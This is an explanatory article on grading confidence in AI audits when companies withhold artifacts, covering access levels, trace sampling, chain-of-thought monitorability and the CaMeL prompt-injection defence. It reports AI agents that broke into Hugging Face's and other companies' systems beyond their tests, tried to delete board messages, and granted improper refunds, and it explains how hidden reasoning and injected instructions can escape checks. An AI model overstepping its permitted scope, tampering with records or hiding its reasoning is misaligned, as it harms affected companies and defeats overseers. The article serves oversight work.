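# Grading confidence in AI system audits when key artifacts are withheld

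## What does an AI audit examine, and what do companies withhold?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds and runs it, against stated criteria. The company being audited, called the auditee, owns most of the evidence and often withholds some of it. How useful the audit's conclusion is then depends on what was missing and whether the auditor's wording reflects those gaps.

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigate the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which were unusually explicit. Three researchers, two from METR and one from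 Redwood Research on contract to METR, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how their reasoning developed and whether they concealed their actions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and they could request data from OpenAI's systems but not pull it themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account except the broad scope and terms of the engagement.

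In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite these limits as a sign of how little authority outside auditors have, and note that no other external investigation took place. METR's account is more favourable to OpenAI. The researchers had planned on two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI also told them that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Still, six days was short: METR has acknowledged, according to the news site The Decoder, that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs.

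### What auditors look at

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. This definition is broad enough to include a university group querying a public chatbot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of frontier AI auditing: rigorous third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". It also proposes four grades of confidence in such audits, called AI Assurance Levels.

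Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers in the Hugging Face investigation, doubts that the field is ready to use the word "audit". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the word implies there are clear claims to check and settled methods for checking them. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. METR mostly calls its own work investigation, assessment or review, but missing evidence causes the same problems whatever the work is called.

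An artifact is any object an auditor can examine. The least revealing is usually the architecture description, which covers a system's components and how they connect, but not what the components contain. A company might disclose that its customer-service assistant consists of a language model, a search tool and a filter on replies, but not the model's instructions or the filter's rules. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares a similar artifact, the untrained model, to a skeleton, because an auditor can learn from it what goes in, what comes out and how the parts fit together. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, for instance, outsiders could see that half of a user's content came from accounts the user did not follow.

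Prompts are text that tells a model what to do. The most important one for an audit is often the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user input. Agents also receive task instructions, and METR asked what these had been in one of its seven questions.

An auditor with full access to an artifact may still examine only a little of it carefully. A trace, for example, records what a system did in one run: its inputs, its outputs, its calls to other software and, if the company keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. METR's main evidence at OpenAI included about 1,300 traces, all with raw chains of thought. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR's three researchers could not read all of this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment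 they described as often unreliable.

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. An auditor who has them can run the model at will, look inside it while it runs, and change it.

Training and company records cover everything else: training data, code, internal test results, risk reports, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. In a 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR used non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An internal document that predates the audit is usually better evidence than a written answer to an auditor's question, because it wasn't written with the auditor in mind.

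### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor designs | Run test sets; search for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each output | Use those internals to guide the search |
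| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, but not to copy its weights | Almost everything in the row below |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations, gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Mount stronger attacks, study internal mechanisms, train the model to bring out dormant capabilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Review how the company built the system; aim tests better |

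(Activations are the values inside the network as it processes an input. Gradients measure how its output would shift under small changes to its inputs or weights.)

The first four rows are ordered by level of access. Outside-the-box access is separate from that order, because a company can open its files while refusing all queries, or do the reverse. The Hugging Face investigation was close to the first case. METR could not query the main model, so it had less than black-box access to it, but it had traces and staff interviews that a black-box tester would not get. An auditor chooses the situation a query tests but not the situation a trace records, and this affects how strong a conclusion can be.

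In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that the known voluntary audits of leading proprietary systems had involved black-box access and a little documentation. Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, an evaluator with an interest in wider access, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company uses the model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

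A few evaluators have since gained much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive material.

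METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August 12, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work involved about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Deep access is not yet the norm. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Brundage and colleagues observed in January that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products, and that deeper access came through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.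 Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that an auditor "had access" unless it specifies to what, for how long and on whose terms.

### Three ways to withhold an artifact

People use "withheld" for three situations that have different effects on an audit. All three occurred in the Hugging Face investigation.

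The auditor may never see an artifact. METR did not query the main model, and it did not see the transcripts from the days after July 13, which were outside the agreed period. Evidence can be missing because the company refused access, because the agreed scope excluded it, or because it was unavailable, as OpenAI's account of the deactivated model suggests. The reason may matter for judging the company, but the auditor lacks the evidence in each case.

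In other cases, the auditor may see only records that the company selected or edited. For their first two visits, METR's researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts were useful for learning how the participants reasoned, but a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or what the others were doing, because the search determined which agents were included. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, using a simpler and broader rule that included every run in the period that had accessed the message board where the agents communicated. To test this selection, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript it had. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board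 activity.

That check worked because METR could compare the first record with a second one, the board itself. Without a second record, an auditor has to take the company's word that a selection is complete. Auditors call a statement they rely on without testing a representation. METR relied on some representations too, including OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. METR could add only that it had noticed no sign of redaction.

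In the remaining situation, the auditor sees the artifact but the public does not. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Redaction was much more extensive in the November assessment of Anthropic. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redaction after the fact doesn't weaken the auditor's own grounds for its conclusions, but readers can no longer check the reasoning and have to trust the auditor.

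That loss can change what readers believe. Anthropic gave METR a private version of a report it had published in August for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public version said the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

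### Why companies withhold

Companies have real reasons to withhold these artifacts, most obviously to protect trade secrets. Cen and colleagues point out that an auditor with the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model could rebuild the system, and they think the training procedure gives away the most intellectual property. More limited access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders who could only send queries inferred a model's characteristics, extracted its training data or trained a cheaper imitation. Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial motive, but people who worry about the pace of AI development might share it.

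Companies also withhold artifacts for security and privacy reasons. Some details of a model or its safeguards would help an attacker, and sharing them with an auditor creates another place to steal them from. The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May others systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked, and treated both episodes as near-misses. Privacy matters most for traces and training data, which can contain what users typed, including medical or financial details they never agreed to show an auditor.

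These reasons justify some kinds of withholding better than others. Protecting a trade secret is a strong reason to keep a document out of a published report, but a weaker reason to keep it from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and see this as a reason to use auditors, who can examine what the public cannot. They suggest, for example, showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run tests on a model without being able to copy it. Such measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it, and an evaluator that works inside several competing companies carries knowledge of each into the next. A company that refuses access on these grounds may be acting in good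 faith, but the auditor still has to report without the artifact.

### "We found no evidence"

Suppose an auditor writes, "We found no evidence that the system deceives its users." If the auditor saw no traces of the system's interactions with users, the statement is true whatever those traces contain. If the company selected the traces, the finding applies to that selection, and how far it generalizes depends on how the company chose them. If the auditor read a complete set that will never be made public, the finding may be very well founded, but readers can't distinguish this case from the other two.

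METR wanted to know whether agents had deleted or altered messages on their message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. In the transcripts it had, METR saw agents try to do this but saw none succeed. It had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, when agents had gained far wider control over the machines that stored the messages, so it did not check those days. METR reported both what it saw and this gap, and concluded that significant tampering was unlikely but that it could not rule it out. "We found no evidence of tampering" would also have been true, but readers would not have learned from it that some days went unchecked.

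## What can an architecture description establish by itself?

An auditor who has only an architecture description can establish little beyond facts that follow from how the system's parts connect, whatever the model has learned. Cen and colleagues point out that one untrained model can become many different systems, so an auditor cannot use it to work out how the trained system behaves. They still think the untrained model is worth having, because an auditor can use it to find glaring flaws, assumptions users should know about, and discrepancies between what a company claims and what it built.

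Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant has a language model, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that pays refunds, and a filter on replies. An architecture description could support a structural claim that some component or connection exists or is missing, such as that no step sends large refunds to an employee for approval. It could also support an upper limit on what the system can do. If the model can take in at most 100,000 tokens at once, it can't consider a longer complaint in one pass. Finally, it could support a guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs. If ordinary software rejects every refund to a card other than the one the customer paid with, no message to the assistant can send the money elsewhere.

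A guarantee based on an architecture description always depends on some other part of the system working as described. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments that AI agents cannot break, includes a proof that certain properties of a tool hold for every agent that uses it, "adversarial or not". The proof assumes isolation, meaning that nothing the agent does can interfere with the tool while the tool is running. An auditor who accepts the proof needs to know nothing about the agent, but still needs to know whether the tool is actually isolated.

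All these claims also require the description to be accurate, complete, current and about the system that customers use. Completeness is easy to overlook. If a developer added a second route to the refund tool for testing and the description omits it, refunds could bypass the card check even though every line of the description is correct. A description can also go out of date when the company changes the system's configuration after the audit, or it may cover a version that the company planned but never released.

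An auditor who has only the architecture description can't test whether the deployed system matches it. The auditor can check the description for contradictions, ask when and why the company wrote it, and ask the company to confirm that it is complete, but that confirmation is another claim by the company. The finding should therefore be conditional: "If the deployed system matches the description dated 3 March, the assistant cannot pay a refund to a different card."

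### How much hidden reasoning a design allows

Reading a model's chain of thought is a more useful check if the model can't reason at length without writing the steps down. The architecture partly determines whether it can. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token, then start again at the bottom with that token added. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that these tokens are the only way to carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through text.

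They call their measure of the room for unwritten reasoning "opaque serial depth". To calculate it, they break the model's computation into a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, usually the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes circuits that store the answer to every possible input. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

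Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable for a real model, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, both at the maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the larger model's bound. They also wrote a program that calculates a bound in seconds from the code that defines the architecture, without trained weights. Its results are about 28% higher than the bounds they worked out by hand.

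Design changes can matter much more than model size. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the network, T is the length of the text in tokens, and C is the number of reasoning steps. The formulas give growth rates and leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers, which carry internal state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
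| Model that reasons in internal states instead of text | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer with L layers, width D and a text length of T tokens. The formula is L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. A 60-layer model with a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the model ran through all its layers twice before writing each token, the figure would double. If it reasoned for 1,000 steps by feeding its internal state back in without writing tokens, the figure would be about 5.2 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain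 of thought that had a depth above 17,000. Their circuits allow slightly different operations from Brown-Cohen's.

This makes the measure good at separating ordinary transformers from designs that allow far more hidden reasoning, but much less informative about whether a particular chain of thought is honest or even legible. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately designed their version not to change with ordinary later training, so that a company can calculate it before training begins. As a result, the figure stays the same even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish during training. A model with a low figure can also still do short pieces of hidden reasoning, some of which could matter.

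The architecture is not quite enough for the calculation either. Sheffield and colleagues also need the training recipe and the settings the company will use in deployment, because these affect which points count as readable. For example, a company could train a model to use ordinary words as a code for its internal states. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) raises a related concern about DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over repeated passes. It concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but that extensive training that rewards only final results might make such a model's internal states much harder to understand.

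When a company keeps its architecture secret, outsiders may get only a statement about depth. OpenAI's Astra model had a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors, for reasons that remain unclear. In response to concerns about Astra's architecture, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the depth of the company's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth either, so they can't calculate the newer models' depth from this statement. Sheffield and colleagues think the statement would allow Astra to be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models. They recommend that companies state depth as a multiple of that of a model whose architecture is public.

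Companies could also let an outside verifier check such statements. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that interviews with employees could be enough, without access to the architecture, if employees could also report false statements directly to the verifier. That would be weaker evidence than checking the calculation, but much better than an unsupported announcement.

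### What CaMeL guarantees

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. One defence is to train the model to resist. Another is to build the system so that the instructions can do little harm even if the model follows them. Debenedetti and colleagues took the second approach in CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025.

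*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a client's name, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that inspects these labels and allows or blocks the call.

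The main guarantee is that untrusted material can't add a step to the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar, have a model format the entries, and email the result to John. An attacker who has planted instructions in a calendar entry can't make the assistant email anyone else, because the plan has no such step, but can change the contents of the email to John.

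Attackers may also be able to influence which steps of a plan the agent carries out. Plans often include choices, such as calling one tool if a search returns a result and another if it doesn't. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, the guarantee is that untrusted data can steer the system among the branches of its plan but can't create a new branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, an attacker can deceive the model that reads the screen and so send the agent down a branch that leads to a malicious website. The guarantee's value therefore depends on what the plans contain, which an auditor can't know from the architecture alone because the privileged model writes a new plan for each request.

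The guarantee also covers only material the system treats as untrusted. CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools, so it offers no protection if a user unknowingly pastes an attacker's text into a request.

The policies also need checking. *SPA* (2026) notes that when a system relies on a separate policy for each tool, its security depends on every policy being correct and complete. CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can block a forbidden action. But Nikolaou and colleagues point out that these policies can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. Their extension checks such requirements against the plan before the agent makes any tool calls.

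Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels, some of them at the boundary with the ordinary software around it. Private information could leak through these gaps. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formalising it a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof about how information flows. In a banking test, an agent built on this alternative resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This is a very good result, but the two failures show that proving one security property doesn't rule out every successful attack.

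In the same test, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness. A company that adopts CaMeL thus has an incentive to leave the checks off, and "our agent uses CaMeL" could be true whether they are on or off. An auditor should find out whether the description covers the policy checks. If it doesn't, the auditor can report that untrusted text cannot add steps to the agent's plan, provided the company built the system as described, but not that the system prevents leaks of customers' data.

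### Same architecture, different behaviour

An auditor cannot determine from opaque serial depth or CaMeL's guarantee how the underlying model is inclined to behave. Even a small amount of extra training can make two models with the same architecture behave very differently.

The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. It results from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training examples, and that isn't just a loss of ability.

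Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had chosen afterwards as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. The lower figure better indicates how common the behaviour was. As a control, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

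An architecture description of GPT-4o written before this fine-tuning would have been just as accurate afterwards, and just as accurate for the control.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI. Fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also produced it, but fine-tuning on good advice did not. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate the misalignment that the insecure code had caused. They also summarise work by other researchers who had produced emergent misalignment with changes as small as a minimal adjustment to one of the model's many weight matrices.

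An architecture description usually includes a model's size, which gives an auditor only a weak hint about the risk of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code, running each comparison twice with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance details of training). Only two of the 12 were consistently misaligned. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. But one model with 70 billion parameters became significantly misaligned with one seed and not the other, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

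The effect also depends on when training stops. In one run, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and showed no significant misalignment. By the end, it scored about three points worse on a ten-point alignment scale than the version trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that companies can usually avoid the problem by stopping earlier. For an auditor, this means that two versions of a model with the same architecture and training data can behave very differently because one trained for longer.

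Adding the training data to the description might not reveal the problem either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. A reviewer reading those sequences would have had no obvious reason to object.

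Some by-design protections would survive a change like this. The shop's card check would still reject a refund to the wrong card, because the model plays no part in the check. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies can also block some unsafe actions even when the model's plan is corrupt. But CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted material can't add new steps would not help if the privileged model itself wrote a harmful plan.

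### Missing safeguards and working safeguards

An architecture description is usually better evidence that a safeguard is missing than that one works. If a shop's AI assistant has no approval step for refunds, no refund goes through one. If it does have an approval step, the step's value depends on whether the company has switched it on, which refunds it applies to, and whether the employee who handles the requests reads them or just clicks "approve". The description might cover which refunds need approval, but it can't show what the employee does.

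A safeguard missing from the description may still exist. The company may have left it out to avoid helping attackers, or because someone drew the diagram for another purpose. Another component may also do the same job, such as a refund tool with a built-in limit. The auditor should ask about these possibilities before reporting the gap. If the company confirms that it has no such safeguard, the auditor can give this more weight than a confirmation that a safeguard works, because companies rarely have a reason to deny having protections they have. Even a confirmed gap shows only that nothing in the design would stop a certain kind of harm, not that the harm has happened.

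Accountants already distinguish between the design of a safeguard and its operation in SOC 2 reports, which many companies request from firms that store or process their data. An independent accountant examines the firm's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, typically 6 to 12 months, according to Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?*. Most large customers require Type 2.

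Suppose a firm requires that people who leave lose access to its systems. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would examine whether the firm has a suitable procedure for this. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, the accountant preparing a Type 2 report would also sample people who left during the period and check that the firm revoked their access. Even if the procedure is well designed, the sample might include someone who could still log in months after leaving. For this reason, as KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains, a Type 1 report can't attest that controls are effective.

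An AI audit that relies only on an architecture description is weaker than a Type 1 report. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* describes Type 1 testing as covering implementation as well as design, so the accountant checks that the controls are in place. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountant also gives an opinion, measured against published criteria, on whether the firm's description of its system is fair. An auditor who has only the description can't do either. The auditor could write that the reply filter, as described, is suitably designed to block customers' card numbers. But the auditor would have to see the filter in the deployed system to write that it is in place, and would have to test it or examine records of what it blocked and let through to write that it works.

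## What do prompts and traces add?

An auditor needs prompts to find out what a company told its system to do, and traces to find out what the system did. An architecture description contains neither. An auditor can also use a random sample of traces to put an upper limit on how often the system fails, which isn't possible with documentation alone.

### What a prompt can establish

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the person responsible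 got round xAI's review process for prompt changes. In February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change.

If xAI's account is right, a short edit to the prompt changed a deployed system's behavior without retraining. An auditor who read the prompt on May 13 would have had an outdated copy by the next morning.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and inviting the public to comment on every change. Outsiders can now match a change in Grok's behaviour to a change in its published wording. They still rely on xAI's word that the published text is the one Grok runs on, and an employee who can get round a review process might also edit the live prompt without updating the public copy. Publication didn't prevent further trouble either. xAI later reversed other changes to Grok's prompts after the chatbot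 gave racist responses, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

Even a current and genuine prompt is weak evidence that the model obeys it. τ-Bench Airline tests an AI agent that handles bookings for simulated airline customers and has a policy document to follow. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the same policy document and similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. If a shop's prompt forbids its assistant to refund more than £100 without approval, an auditor can report that the company gave this instruction, but needs other evidence to report that the assistant follows it.

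An auditor can also learn from what a prompt leaves out. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise, and an auditor could have noticed that gap by reading the prompts alone. All four prompts also stated that Claude had no internet access. A misconfiguration made this false, but an auditor would have had to examine the network to discover it.

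A company's system prompt may not include all of an agent's instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that instructions can also come from the task and from the software around the model, as well as from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. A trace that records the complete input avoids this problem.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift happens when the setup an auditor examined stops matching the one the company runs. Grok's altered prompt was an abrupt case. More often, a company updates the model, adds a tool or rewords a prompt for ordinary reasons without telling the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer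 hold. They also want automated monitoring for the parts of a system that change fastest.

One practical way to detect drift is for the company to record a fingerprint of the prompt, tool list and settings with every trace. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any of these change. The auditor can then tell which traces came from the audited configuration, and the company can later show, without making the prompt public, that it still runs that configuration.

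The software that tests a system can drift as well. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed the errors within five weeks. The programs that run, record and grade agents change every few weeks, so a leaderboard can list a model from February beside one from July that different code graded. On a related benchmark, a correct and announced change to the grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An auditor who compares a system's results before and after an update therefore has to check that the grader stayed the same.

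### How many traces are enough?

A single trace can prove that a behaviour occurs. If the shop's assistant once gave a customer's address to a stranger, an auditor with that trace can report it without statistics, no matter who picked the trace. Kirgis and colleagues note that for safety questions a few confirmed incidents may be all an evaluator needs, so evaluators should focus on not missing any.

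To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the auditor needs a random sample. Suppose a share p of all traces contain a failure, and the auditor reads n traces drawn at random. The chance that any one of them is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds no failures and wants to know how high p could plausibly be. The usual answer is the value of p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

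(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

When a random sample of traces contains no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. The bound is about 1% for 300 traces and about 0.1% for 3,000. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one failure. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

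These bounds are less reassuring for a busy system. If the shop's assistant handles a million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the auditor would have to read 300,000 traces and find no failures. A single failure among 300 traces raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If the reader notices only half of them, the bound doubles, because failures are twice as common as the ones the reader notices. This matters when AI models do the reading, as they did for most of METR's work at OpenAI. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking an AI reader's labels against human judgments, on logs that nobody used when writing the reader's instructions.

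Finally, the bound applies only to the set of traces the auditor sampled from. A sample from March supports a conclusion about April only if the configuration and the customers' requests stayed much the same.

### What withholding does to the bound

Suppose the company withholds 2% of its traces and the auditor knows nothing about them. In the worst case, every one of them contains a failure. If the auditor reads 300 random traces from the other 98% and finds no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, which is three times what it would be if nothing were withheld.

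| Random traces read, with no failures | Bound if nothing is missing | Bound if 2% are missing | Bound if 10% are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Reading more traces soon stops helping, because the bound can't fall below the share of traces that are missing. An auditor who has already read a few thousand would gain more by negotiating for the missing 2% than by reading another 27,000.

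The worst case is sometimes far-fetched. If the missing traces come from a week when a storage server failed, the auditor might reasonably assume that they resemble the rest, and should state that assumption in the report. The assumption would be much riskier if the company had held back conversations that led to complaints or lawsuits, since failures are more likely there. Other records can also replace some of the missing evidence. For example, if the shop's payment records cover every refund, the auditor can look for improper refunds in the missing conversations without reading them.

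The rule of three gives no valid upper bound on the failure rate if the company picks the sample. The rule depends on the chance that a random draw misses every failure, and a company that chooses the traces controls that chance. Suppose 3,000 of a system's 10,000 conversations went wrong. The company could hand over only the 7,000 clean ones, and an auditor who applied the rule would report a failure rate below 0.05% when the true rate was 30%.

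Even an honest selection of transcripts can miss incidents. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

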